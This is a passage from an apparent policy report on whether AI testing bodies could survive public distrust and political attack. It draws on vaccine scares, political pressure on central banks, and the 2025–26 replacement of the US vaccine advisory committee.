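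*Changing parental perceptions to childhood immunisations during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that, in British surveys of parents from 2020 to 2022, vaccine refusal generally rose while concern about MMR fell. Attitudes to childhood vaccines worsened markedly among people who had taken fewer than three doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Distrust of COVID-19 vaccines may have spread to childhood vaccines, or a general distrust of vaccines may have put the same people off both. The surveys did not link the recent decline in MMR uptake to parents' confidence in the vaccine.

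*Parental hesitancy and refusal toward routine childhood vaccination*, published in 2026, looked only at parents whose children had completed their routine vaccines before the pandemic. Asked to decide again today, 9.7 percent said they would refuse and another 23.4 percent were hesitant. Nobody had asked these parents the same question before the pandemic, and some may already have had doubts when they vaccinated their children. *The impact of COVID-19 on general vaccine acceptance*, a 2026 review of low- and middle-income countries, includes one Turkish study in which hesitancy rose from 10.6 percent of parents in 2020 to 20 percent in 2021, and another in which it barely changed.

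In the United States, MMR coverage among children entering kindergarten peaked at 95.2 percent in 2019–20 and has since fallen to 92.5 percent, with similar declines for other vaccines, according to The Dispatch. Yet *Global, regional, and national trends in routine childhood vaccination coverage* cites confidence in childhood vaccines of around 90 percent among American parents from 2020 to 2022. Later American figures are even harder to interpret because federal vaccine advice began to change in 2025. On this evidence, the pandemic probably made some people who already distrusted COVID-19 vaccines warier of other vaccines, but trust in childhood vaccination did not collapse overall.

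### What decided how far distrust spread

The damage from a vaccine scare seems to depend heavily on its political use. Sanofi's announcement was the same everywhere, and most countries that used Dengvaxia simply updated their guidelines and labels. In the Philippines, officials of the new Duterte administration raised the alarm in public, as *A Crisis of Confidence* (2020) recounts, and some people claimed in the media that the vaccine had killed children. Larson told the broadcaster VOA that the scare was an opportunity to attack the previous government. Politics can't explain the whole reaction, because the Philippines had also vaccinated schoolchildren on a large scale, so more families there had cause for alarm. But the Pakistani evidence also suggests that political use matters, since a true and widely reported scandal did little damage where the Taliban had few sympathisers.

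Group identity affected who reacted. People in Islamist districts of Pakistan and Black men in the United States had reasons to see the scandal in their country as something done to people like them. Personal experience with doctors may have offered some protection, because the Tuskegee draft found smaller effects among Black women and veterans, who had had more contact with them. British parents had no such shared grievance. Among them, the better-educated reacted most, probably because they followed medical news more closely. In the United States, Chang found a wider education gap in states where the media covered the controversy more.

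Distrust of people also seems to spread to more vaccines than distrust of a product does. Pakistani health workers bring several vaccines to each home, and a parent who thought the workers were spies had a reason to refuse all of the vaccines. A British parent who feared MMR could refuse that one injection, and many did. But Anderberg and colleagues found that some of the distrust still spilled over to other vaccines.

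School vaccination requirements may also have limited the fall in uptake. American children must show proof of immunisation before they start school, while British children do not. MMR uptake fell by about two percentage points in the United States and more than ten in Britain. But the American media were also slow to take up the story, so the requirement explains at most part of the difference.

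How long distrust lasted varied even more. In Pakistan the effect was weaker for children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators had begun to work with local religious leaders and to carry religious texts and videos supporting vaccination. British uptake recovered after about five years, and the gap between better- and less-educated parents closed. In the United States the gap persisted. Qian, Chou and Lai (2020) found in *Confirmatory Bias in Health Decisions* that a trend to delay MMR lasted from 1998 to 2011, driven by college-educated parents. Confidence in vaccines in the Philippines was rising again by 2019 but had not returned to its 2015 level. In *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, policymakers there describe the recovery as "endless". Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research on French colonial medicine in Central Africa that found the damage lasted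 for generations.

The CIA's ruse in Pakistan was a real abuse, but its effect faded quickly, so real abuse does not always leave deeper distrust than a refuted claim. Unlike in the other cases, people whom the doubters already trusted spoke up for the vaccines. That may be why the effect faded, but there are too few cases to be sure.

### When citizens do not make the choice

Citizens don't accept or refuse AI evaluations as they do vaccines, so public distrust weakens a testing body only when an official cuts its budget, a legislator changes the law or a developer stops cooperating. The effect sizes from vaccines therefore can't go directly into the common-shock model. If support for AI testing fell by five points, a government might ignore the drop or close the testing centre.

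The vaccine cases also don't show vaccination programmes failing together. In these studies, only the Dengvaxia programme ended. The others lost some users but continued. So the evidence supports the claim that distrust can spread to measures that did not cause it, but not the further claim that those measures then fail.

Where testing is voluntary, developers can refuse it much as parents can refuse a vaccine, but the problem is worse because there are only a handful of developers, so each refusal removes a large share of the protection. They also have a commercial reason to refuse, and could use a scandal at one evaluator as an excuse to drop another they still trusted. A legal duty to submit to testing could keep developers' doubts from turning directly into refusals, as school vaccine requirements may have done with American parents.

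The way distrust spread between vaccines is probably a better guide to AI safety than how much it spread. An accusation against the people who run the tests would be more dangerous than a fault in one test, because the same evaluators work for several developers and advise governments. The accusation's effect should depend on which party takes it up, so the same scandal could destroy a testing body in one country and do little harm to its counterpart in another. If people distrust scientists more than science, as Eichengreen and colleagues found, politicians could attack the testers while still supporting tests, and replace the staff without abolishing the institution.

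Recovery would be harder for AI safety bodies. Pakistan's vaccinators were still going door to door when parents began to change their minds, so those parents could still get their children vaccinated. If a government disbands an AI testing team during a year of distrust, the specialists will have found other jobs by the time trust returns.

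## Market and historical data: political pressure on central banks

Central banks may be a closer comparison than vaccines, because the fate of an AI testing body depends more on politicians than on individual citizens. Central banks have the longest record of politicians attacking an expert body. They also offer the best measurements, because traders continually bet on what a central bank will do next.

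### Why governments hand interest rates to experts

A central bank sets short-term interest rates. Lower rates encourage borrowing and hiring but tend to raise prices later, so a government facing an election has a reason to want them low. The main economic argument for central bank independence applies even to a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They called the problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to promise in advance is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

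Suppose a government promises stable prices. If workers believe it, they accept modest pay rises. Once they have signed their contracts, a little surprise inflation makes labour cheaper, and firms hire more people. The government would then gain by breaking its promise. But workers can see this coming, so they don't believe the promise and demand higher pay from the start. In a simple version of a model by Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), the government picks the inflation rate π that maximises

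b(π − πᵉ) − π²/2

where πᵉ is the inflation people expect, b is the value the government puts on extra jobs, and the last term is the harm that inflation does. Once πᵉ is fixed, the government does best with π = b. Everyone can work this out beforehand, so πᵉ also equals b and the first term vanishes. The country has inflation of b and no extra jobs. It would be better off if someone with a smaller b made the decision.

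The US Federal Reserve has several protections meant to keep the decision with such people. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause". The Fed has its own income, so Congress cannot pressure it through the annual budget. Since 2012 it has also had a published inflation target of 2 percent, which lets the public see when it is failing.

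These protections last only as long as politicians and courts uphold them. In 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed a charter extension for the Second Bank of the United States, the Fed's predecessor. The country then had no central bank until 1913, a period the Court calls an era of ruinous financial panics.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. That doesn't prove that independence lowers inflation, because voters who hate inflation may both insist on an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. More recent studies avoid this problem by following one country over time.

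### What traders expected after presidential tweets

Donald Trump criticised the Fed on Twitter many times in his first term, nearly always for keeping interest rates too high. Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, used the tweets to test whether traders thought the Fed could resist him. They measured how prices changed, from just before each tweet to a few minutes after, for futures contracts whose payoff depends on the Fed's interest rate in a particular month. Other important news rarely arrives in so short a time. If traders had thought the Fed immune to pressure, the tweets should not have moved prices.

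Expected interest rates fell by an average of 0.26 basis points per tweet (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and by 0.64 for the most distant contracts. The Fed usually moves rates by 25 basis points at a time, so the average tweet raised the chance of a cut by about one percentage point. Across all the tweets, the falls total 10 basis points for the nearer contracts and 27 for the most distant. Contracts that expired before the Fed's next meeting hardly moved. They served as a control group because no decision could affect them.

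The totals rise to 64 and 115 basis points when measured over a whole day. Traders may need that long to digest a tweet, but a longer window also gives unrelated news more time to affect the result, so the smaller figures are more trustworthy.

Prices of US government bonds rose after the interference, as yields fell at every maturity up to 30 years, and share prices rose too. Lower interest rates benefit most investors in the short run. Bondholders lose from political pressure only if they expect it to cause enough inflation to outweigh that gain, and in those years they apparently did not.

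Whether the Fed itself gave in to the pressure is harder to establish. It cut rates three times in 2019, and a statistical model in the same paper suggests that monetary policy loosened in response to the tweets. Share prices and output rose afterwards, whereas both should have fallen if the tweets had instead revealed bad news about the economy. The Fed also pays attention to market expectations, so the tweets could have influenced it by changing what traders expected, even if its officials ignored the president.

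### What pressure did to prices over a decade

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) measures the longer-term effects of such pressure. Presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 record more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them, and Bill Clinton had six in eight years. But a president may just want advice in a recession, so the number of contacts does not by itself measure pressure.

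To separate political pressure from advice, Drechsel relied on one well-documented episode. Nixon wanted low interest rates before the 1972 election and met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Burns reportedly gave in. Drechsel used a statistical model to look for other occasions with the same pattern of more meetings, lower interest rates and higher prices. The model assumes that political pressure was the main cause of the surge in meetings in late 1971.

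By this estimate, six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises the price level by about 7 percent over the following decade. An earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the rise at more than 8 percent. Output and unemployment did not improve, which the time-inconsistency argument predicts. The initial rise in prices is partly an assumption, because the model uses it to identify pressure, but the size and persistence of the rise are findings.

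1971 was an unusual year, in which the United States also stopped converting dollars into gold. To check whether this affected the results, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock for 1971 without the data on meetings, and found only a brief rise in prices. Adding a second episode, Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, gave similar results. Still, nearly all the model's evidence about pressure comes from two presidents of the same era.

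Seven percent over a decade adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to inflation. Inflation figures come out every month, but a voter could hardly notice a difference that small or trace it to a conversation in the White House years before. Drechsel also found that people's expectations of inflation rose only after a fairly long delay. So the feedback on central banks is fast only when traders foresee trouble.

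### Pressure in other countries

In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder reviewed analysts' regular reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards and found that about one in ten faced political pressure in an average year. The true figure may be higher, because analysts probably miss private threats. Politicians nearly always wanted lower interest rates. Legal independence did not reliably prevent the pressure, and inflation tended to be higher where central banks faced it.

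Populists often attack unelected experts, but they have seldom repealed the laws that make central banks independent. Instead they put public pressure on the banks. In *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (2023), Michael Gavin and Mark Manger found that populist governments were more likely than others to do this, and that they tended to get lower interest rates unless financial markets constrained them. If populists treat AI safety bodies the same way, most of the damage won't show up in a count of repealed laws.

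Turkey is the extreme case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors in under two years. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19 percent. When trading resumed, the lira fell by as much as 15 percent. The next governor cut rates anyway, and by October 2022 official annual inflation was above 85 percent. Erdoğan changed course only after winning re-election in 2023, when a new team began to raise rates towards 50 percent.

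Investors in Turkey gave about as clear a warning as markets can give, and it took more than two years to have an effect. Market reactions like this make interference economically damaging, but a leader who accepts the damage, or who has a different theory of what causes inflation, can keep interfering.

### The disputes over Lisa Cook and Jerome Powell

In August 2025 Trump announced he was firing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied the allegations and sued, and lower courts let her stay in office while the case continued. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* that a replacement would give Trump's appointees a majority on the board.

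The Justice Department then opened a criminal investigation of the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, over his testimony to Congress about the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. A judge blocked the investigation's subpoenas in March, according to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *Federal Judge Blocks Subpoenas Of Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026). Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that considers Fed nominees, had refused to support any nominee until the matter was settled. The department closed the investigation in late April, which cleared the way for the Senate to confirm Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, as Powell's successor in May. Powell stayed on as a governor, although Trump had threatened to fire him if he did.

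On June 29 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could remain in office during the lawsuit. The majority held that a president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook, if true, would justify dismissal, but said this depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. In the Court's view, the key question is whether the charge really shows that someone is unfit for office or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. The same question is a good test for attacks on AI evaluators, because a real conflict of interest and a pretext can look much the same in a headline.

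The ruling didn't end either dispute. The White House set up a committee to consider the charges against Cook, made up of Trump's chief economic adviser, the head of the federal employment discrimination agency and Trump's pick for labor secretary. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’* (2026) puts the hearing on December 14. In the Powell case, the Fed's inspector general found lax oversight of the renovation but no grounds for a criminal referral. Reuters' *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed’s Powell, spokesperson says* (2026) adds that the attorney general has not ruled out a further look at the project.

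Investors reacted most strongly in July 2025, when news organisations reported that Trump was about to fire Powell. The dollar and share prices dropped, and the yield on 30-year government bonds rose above 5 percent. Within about an hour Trump said the firing was "highly unlikely", and most of the moves reversed. The response to Cook's dismissal a month later was much smaller. Short-term yields fell and long-term yields rose, both by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is consistent with traders expecting lower rates now and slightly more inflation later. When the investigation of Powell became public in January 2026, gold reached a record price, but share prices ended the day slightly higher. The long-run inflation expectations implied by bond prices barely moved on either occasion.

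Investors may have stayed calm because they expected the courts and the Senate to protect the Fed, as they largely did. Trump wanted much lower interest rates, yet by late June 2026 the Fed had not changed its main rate that year, and some of its policymakers were talking about raising it. But Drechsel found that expectations respond late, so a quiet first year doesn't support strong conclusions.

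### Whether AI safety has a comparable signal

The time-inconsistency argument applies well to AI. A developer may sincerely promise to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold. But by the time a model crosses it, the developer has already paid to build the model and a rival may be weeks behind, so breaking the promise is much more tempting than before. A government that hopes for economic growth from AI faces a similar temptation. Both have reason to give the decision to someone who will not be tempted in the same way.

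In monetary policy, though, a weak promise hurts the government straight away, because workers demand higher wages and lenders charge more interest. Hardly anyone charges an AI developer more because its safety promises are weak. Rival developers may hurry if they expect the promise to fail, but the resulting danger is spread across everyone, so the developer that made the promise bears only a small part of it.

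No widely traded asset's price depends mainly on the quality of AI testing. Shares in companies that develop or sell AI come closest, but their prices could easily mislead. If a government closed its testing centre, investors might expect faster releases and lower costs, and share prices might rise, as they did when Trump attacked the Fed. A president who watched the stock market would then conclude that the closure had succeeded.

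Few people would lose money immediately if a testing centre closed, either. The first to lose would be its staff and a few contractors. Banks and hospitals that use AI models would lose a source of independent information, and some might have to pay for their own tests, but most would notice only after something went wrong. Insurers that cover AI-related losses may be an exception. By contrast, pension funds, banks and insurance companies all over the world hold government bonds, so a threat to the Fed quickly worries people with money and influence.

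AI safety has no equivalent of the monthly inflation figure. The number of reported AI incidents comes closest, but it can rise simply because companies report more honestly. A testing body could still publish figures that would quickly reveal interference, such as the share of frontier models it tested before release and how many days of access it had to each. Legislators could infer from a sudden drop that somebody had weakened the testing, but not how much more dangerous the models had become.

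An American AI safety agency would also struggle to get the Fed's legal protection. On the day of the Cook ruling, the Court let presidents fire the heads of most other independent agencies at will. It exempted the Fed largely because Congress had created independent national banks in 1791 and 1816. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for similar precedents from the country's founding in future cases, and AI testing has no obvious one.

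The Fed's survival is encouraging mainly for bodies that are protected by more than their expertise. The Fed also had a statute, a senator willing to block nominations, and investors whose losses a president could see within the hour. Nobody can say how much each contributed, and they may have worked together. The Court said it did not want to "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions, and it would be unlikely to give that reason in a case about a small testing centre.

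### What prices cannot show about trust

A futures price reflects what traders think the Fed will do, not whether citizens accept its right to do it. Traders could expect a deeply unpopular central bank to keep its independence because the courts protect it, or a popular one to give in to a determined president. Prices also mostly reflect the views of people with the most money to invest, who may see inflation differently from people with large debts.

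Prices also can't measure attacks that never happened. If presidents hold back because they fear how bondholders will react, the market has protected the central bank, but the data won't show it. And because each country normally has only one central bank, these studies can't show whether distrust of one expert body spreads to others, as the vaccine studies can.

Public trust in central banks has fallen before while market confidence held. Bianchi and colleagues note that polls recorded a fall in public confidence in central banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Yet investors spent most of the following decade lending to the US government at unusually low interest rates. Someone judging the Fed's public standing from bond prices in those years would have missed the loss of trust.

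## A case study of replaced advisers: US vaccine policy since 2025

By law, a president can remove a Federal Reserve governor only for cause, but the experts who advise the US government on vaccines had no such protection. On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). Hundreds of federal and state rules refer to the committee's advice, so the dismissals tested what happens to such rules when a politician replaces the experts they rely on.

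### How one committee came to trigger so many rules

The Surgeon General set up ACIP in 1964, when several new vaccines were reaching the market. It has up to 19 voting members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2025). The health secretary appoints them for overlapping terms of up to four years. The committee's role is formally advisory. Its members review the evidence, vote in public and send their recommendations to the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who decides whether to adopt them.

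Congress gradually gave ACIP's advice legal force. In 1993 it created Vaccines for Children, which supplies free vaccines to children who are uninsured or eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. ACIP draws up the list of vaccines that Vaccines for Children buys. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act required most private insurers to cover recommended vaccines without charge. A 2022 law extended similar duties to more of Medicaid and to the drug plans in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

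What triggers required coverage varies by type of insurance, according to *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States*, from the health policy research group KFF. Private insurers must cover a vaccine once the CDC director adopts a recommendation for it, while for traditional Medicaid the committee's recommendation is enough. Medicare Part B, which mostly pays for doctors' services, doesn't depend on ACIP. Congress wrote Part B's free coverage of vaccines against pneumococcal disease, hepatitis B, influenza and COVID-19 into the statute, so a new committee cannot remove it.

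States tied their own rules to the committee too. *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law* (2025), by ASTHO, the association of state health officials, counts nearly 600 state and territorial laws and regulations that cite ACIP, across 49 states, three territories and Washington, DC. Missouri's school-entry law requires vaccination "in accordance with" the committee's recommendations, whereas Hawaii's health department may choose whether to adopt them. In Maine, pharmacists can give adults the vaccines that ACIP recommends, and in Minnesota, dentists who vaccinate must follow its guidelines.

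This arrangement made sense for a small state, which got up-to-date rules without paying for its own committee. But ACIP's legal basis was still the health secretary's general power to appoint advisers. Legislators had given the committee's advice large consequences but had done little to protect its members.

### From the dismissals to the court order

Kennedy argued that the committee had lost the public's confidence because of conflicts of interest. He had already begun to change its recommendations, announcing on May 27 that the government no longer recommended COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children or healthy pregnant women. No new data accompanied the change, according to KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access* (2025).

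In late August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded that she agree in advance to approve ACIP's recommendations, which Kennedy denied. Kennedy's deputy became acting director. A recommendation normally needs both a committee vote and the director's approval before private insurers have to act on it. People Kennedy had chosen now controlled both steps, which had looked like separate checks.

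The new committee voted in September to stop recommending the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (MMRV) for children under four, who could still have two separate injections. It also left each patient to decide with a clinician whether to be vaccinated against COVID-19. In December the CDC stopped recommending that every baby get the hepatitis B vaccine at birth, leaving the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative for the virus.

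The largest change bypassed the committee. On January 5, 2026, Kennedy's department cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children. Neither the CDC's experts nor ACIP, in a public meeting, had reviewed the new schedule, according to KFF's *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026). The department argued that the United States recommended more vaccines than comparable countries, and cited Denmark as a model. KFF replies that none of the 20 countries in the department's comparison recommended vaccines against as few diseases as Denmark.

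The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, and other medical groups had sued over the COVID-19 changes. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, they amended the complaint four times as the government took further action. On March 16 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, largely sided with them. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy found a breach of the law requiring federal advisory panels to be balanced, and called appointees "distinctly unqualified". His order stopped 13 of them from serving, blocked the January schedule and set aside votes the new committee had taken.

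The government appealed only the ban on the 13 appointees. At the hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge said Murphy had not explained what legal authority justified it. The Commonwealth Fund's *New Federal Vaccine Recommendations Introduce Ambiguity* predicts that a final resolution will take years.

Murphy's order restored the old recommendations but not a working committee. ACIP has not met since March. A new charter in June narrowed its role in recommending vaccines, and the health department is taking nominations for new members until December 31, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said at a medical conference this autumn that nobody was deciding whether to recommend an extra, early dose of measles vaccine for babies during the current outbreak. *CDC vaccine policy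 recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) describes the same inaction just after the Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine that did well in older adults.

President Trump tried another approach on August 10, signing an executive order that calls for fewer childhood vaccines and for separate injections in place of the combined MMR vaccine. Mosbergen (2026) explains in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* that the order also presses states to loosen their vaccine requirements. KFF (2026) expects no immediate or sweeping effect, partly because courts have blocked similar moves (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*).

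Kennedy's actions can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters elected the president who chose him and the health secretary has the power to appoint ACIP's members. That argument would justify new members with different priorities, but it is a weaker defence of a schedule that skipped public review or of appointments that a court found unlawful. ACIP's loss of influence was a collapse rather than a scientific correction, because the changes did not follow new evidence that the vaccines were more dangerous or the diseases less so.

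### Which rules moved with the committee

| Rule | What triggers it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A recommendation that the CDC director adopts | Mostly unchanged, except for extra doses of HPV vaccine and MMRV for children under four |
| Vaccines for Children | ACIP's own list | The committee voted to drop MMRV for children under four; additions stopped in March 2026 |
| Pharmacists' powers | State law, which often cites ACIP | Access to COVID-19 vaccines became uncertain in states that did not act |
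| School entry | State law, which sometimes cites ACIP | Almost unchanged |
| Medicare Part B | Four vaccines named in the statute | Unchanged |

Insurance coverage barely changed. The January schedule moved the recommendations for rotavirus, influenza and four other vaccines into a category called shared clinical decision-making, in which a family decides with a doctor, and insurers must cover vaccines in that category too. The exception was the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. The new schedule recommended one dose instead of two or three, so insurers no longer had to pay for additional doses, which cost more than $300 each. Murphy's order has since blocked that change.

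Pharmacies, where most adults get their vaccinations, were more exposed to changes in federal advice because state law typically lets pharmacists give only what the CDC or ACIP recommends. KFF found that by late September 2025, 26 states had moved to let pharmacists give COVID-19 vaccines without a prescription. In most of the others, it was unclear whether pharmacists could go beyond the narrower federal advice. States also had to wait for the CDC to adopt ACIP's September vote before they could start ordering that season's COVID-19 vaccines for the Vaccines for Children program, according to ASTHO's *Downstream Effects of CDC Adopting ACIP Recommendations for COVID-19 and MMRV Vaccines*.

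School vaccine requirements hardly changed. The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) lists 102 state bills on vaccine requirements or exemptions in the year to July 2026, of which 84 sought to loosen the rules. Only two of the 102 became law, and both made minor changes in New Hampshire. One lets more kinds of clinician sign exemption forms, and the other concerns adults who live in foster homes. The count excludes changes that health departments make by regulation.

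Of the four kinds of rule in the table that depend on ACIP, three changed in part and none stopped working. This outcome is much milder than the worked example of a backlash, which had an 80 percent chance of collapse. But the case may understate the danger, because the court stepped in only ten weeks after the largest change.

The rules also kept ACIP's last valid recommendations in force when it stopped meeting, so an idle committee did less harm to existing vaccines than a hostile one. New vaccines don't get this protection, because insurers don't have to cover a vaccine until somebody recommends it. A similar default would give less protection under an AI law that relied on a single testing body, because last year's test results are weak evidence about this year's model.

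### Who stepped in

The Academy of Pediatrics was the obvious replacement. From 1995 to 2024 it had agreed a joint childhood schedule with the CDC, and in 2025 it began to publish a separate one. Twelve other national health organisations have endorsed its 2026 schedule, according to AJMC, a health-care journal. States followed quickly. Kates and Bell (2026), in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, counted nine states in September 2025 that had stopped relying on federal advice for all childhood vaccines, and 25 by January 20. (Both counts treat Washington, DC as a state.)

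But the Academy can't put a vaccine on the Vaccines for Children list or require a private insurer to pay for one. It also lacks the government's resources. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the professional societies' advice a "Band-Aid" that is necessary but not a long-term solution.

Fourteen states formed two alliances. California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington created the West Coast Health Alliance, which issued its own advice on COVID-19, influenza and RSV, another respiratory virus, for the winter of 2025–26. Ten states from Maine to Maryland formed the Northeast Public Health Collaborative with New York City. Both alliances later said they would follow the Academy's childhood schedule, so for those vaccines they mostly added official backing to existing advice.

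The insurers' trade association said its members would keep covering every vaccine on the earlier schedule until the end of 2026. States can't regulate the benefits in plans from employers who insure their own staff, and those plans cover 57 percent of people with employer-sponsored insurance. For people in those plans, the pledge was the main safeguard against a narrower federal schedule. It is voluntary and expires this month.

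Changes to state law should last longer. A few legislatures acted before Kennedy dismissed any advisers. In 2025 Maryland tied some of its rules to the recommendations in force at the end of 2024, as ASTHO describes, and Colorado let its insurance commissioner keep the January 2025 version. The Association of Immunization Managers counted 40 bills in 2026 that mainly responded to federal policy, up from three in 2025, and 36 of them would have loosened a tie to ACIP. Fourteen of the 40 became law, in 11 states and Washington, DC.

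The bills used three methods. Ten deleted the references to ACIP, 21 kept ACIP but added other bodies with equal or greater weight, and five froze the reference at an earlier date. Freezing the reference blocks hostile changes, but also new vaccines unless somebody has the power to add them. California dealt with this by using the federal advice as of January 1, 2025 as a baseline and letting its health department modify it.

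These laws may have made vaccine policy depend on state political appointees instead of federal ones. Of the 36 bills, 34 gave a role to the state's health department or commissioner. Governors usually appoint health commissioners, so a governor hostile to vaccines could use that power to change state policy, much as Kennedy changed federal policy by replacing its advisers. New York's new laws look harder to undermine this way, because they refer to several medical societies as well as the commissioner, and politicians don't appoint those societies' experts.

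All these substitutes get their legitimacy from medical expertise, as ACIP did. They could replace ACIP because Kennedy did not control them. If the public had lost faith in doctors altogether, the Academy's schedule would have been no more useful than ACIP's. The American case is therefore good evidence about what happens when expert advisers lose political support, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the public loses trust in experts generally.

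### A division by party

According to News From The States, 29 states and Washington, DC, including every state with a Democratic governor, had rejected at least some of the federal advice on childhood vaccines by March 10, 2026. In January, the only states with Republican governors that had done so were Alaska, Mississippi, New Hampshire and Vermont. Alaska and Mississippi differed from the federal advice only by still recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth. Of the 11 states that passed laws loosening their ties to ACIP in the latest legislative sessions, only Vermont had a Republican governor.

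The governor's party seems to matter independently of how a state usually votes. Kansas and Kentucky usually vote Republican for president, but their Democratic governors' administrations left the federal schedule. Virginia followed the schedule under a Republican governor, then announced in February 2026 that it would stop, a month after the Democrat Abigail Spanberger took office. Virginians had just elected her, so the change may partly reflect what voters wanted, but the scientific evidence had not changed in those few weeks. Voters matter too, since New Hampshire and Vermont usually vote Democratic for president and left the schedule under Republican governors.

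Some states moved in the other direction. A study of state COVID-19 vaccine policy, described in CIDRAP's *US states took divergent actions in absence of federal COVID vaccine guidance*, found that 31 states strengthened access or the systems behind it, 13 weakened them, and five did some of each. Where a family lives now affects its access to vaccines more than it did in 2024.

### Trust, vaccination and measles

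Kennedy's department gave declining trust as one reason for the shorter schedule. But KFF reported in January that most American parents did not think the government recommended too many vaccines. Those who wanted fewer were concentrated among supporters of Trump's and Kennedy's political movements, who were a minority of parents.

The changes do not seem to have won trust back. In KFF's polls, the share of Americans who trust the CDC for information about vaccines fell from more than 60 percent in 2023 to under half in January 2026. Trust fell most among Democrats, and any gain among Republicans was too small to offset this. Large majorities of parents in both parties still trusted their child's paediatrician, which may be why families took the disruption fairly calmly. A paediatrician in Atlanta told NPR that parents at her practice were not asking about the August order (*5 questions parents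 may have after Trump's latest vaccine move*, 2026).

It is too early to say how the changes affected vaccination. MMR coverage among children entering kindergarten was already falling before 2025, and exemptions from school requirements reached a record 3.6 percent in 2024–25, a school year that began before Kennedy took office. The country recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since the early 1990s, but the surge began with an outbreak in West Texas that January, months before the dismissals. The low coverage that let the later outbreaks start also predates the changes in federal policy, though those changes may have made the outbreaks harder to control.

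Kindergarten figures also lag behind events by years. Most children get their first MMR injection at about the age of one but don't start kindergarten until five, and a baby who missed a hepatitis B vaccine in December 2025 won't appear in the figures until about 2031. The federal government is collecting less information too. From 2026, states no longer have to report several measures of immunisation among children on public insurance, who make up nearly four in ten American children.

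The substitutes kept vaccines available for many families but did not restore a shared source of advice. They probably could not have, because any state that rejected the federal schedule added to the number of schedules in use. Parents in Oregon and Texas now get different official advice about the same vaccines. That is a drawback, but the alternative for Democratic-led states was to accept a schedule that most of the medical profession thought unsafe.

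Other countries, and other fields, may lack the means to do the same. American states already had their own health departments and power over school entry, and the Academy of Pediatrics had decades of experience in writing vaccine schedules. Most parents also had a doctor they trusted, regardless of their view of the federal government. A country with one national regulator and no strong professional bodies could have lost far more from the same dismissals. ACIP is also a single case, and litigation over it continues.

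## Case studies of populist attacks on regulators and disinformation researchers

Kennedy kept the vaccine committee but replaced its members, a tactic populist governments have also used in other countries. Populists claim to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite, and they can easily count unelected specialists among that elite. Bauer and Becker (2020), in *Democratic backsliding, populism, and public administration*, describe four strategies these governments use on the bureaucracy. A grid in Civil Service World's *Populists in power* shows that the choice of strategy depends on whether the leader has a use for a strong state and how firmly established the bureaucracy is.

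| | Fragile bureaucracy | Robust bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wants to use the state | Capture (Viktor Orbán, Hungary) | Reform (Christoph Blocher, Switzerland) |
| Leader distrusts the state | Dismantle (Alberto Fujimori, Peru) | Sabotage (Donald Trump, United States) |

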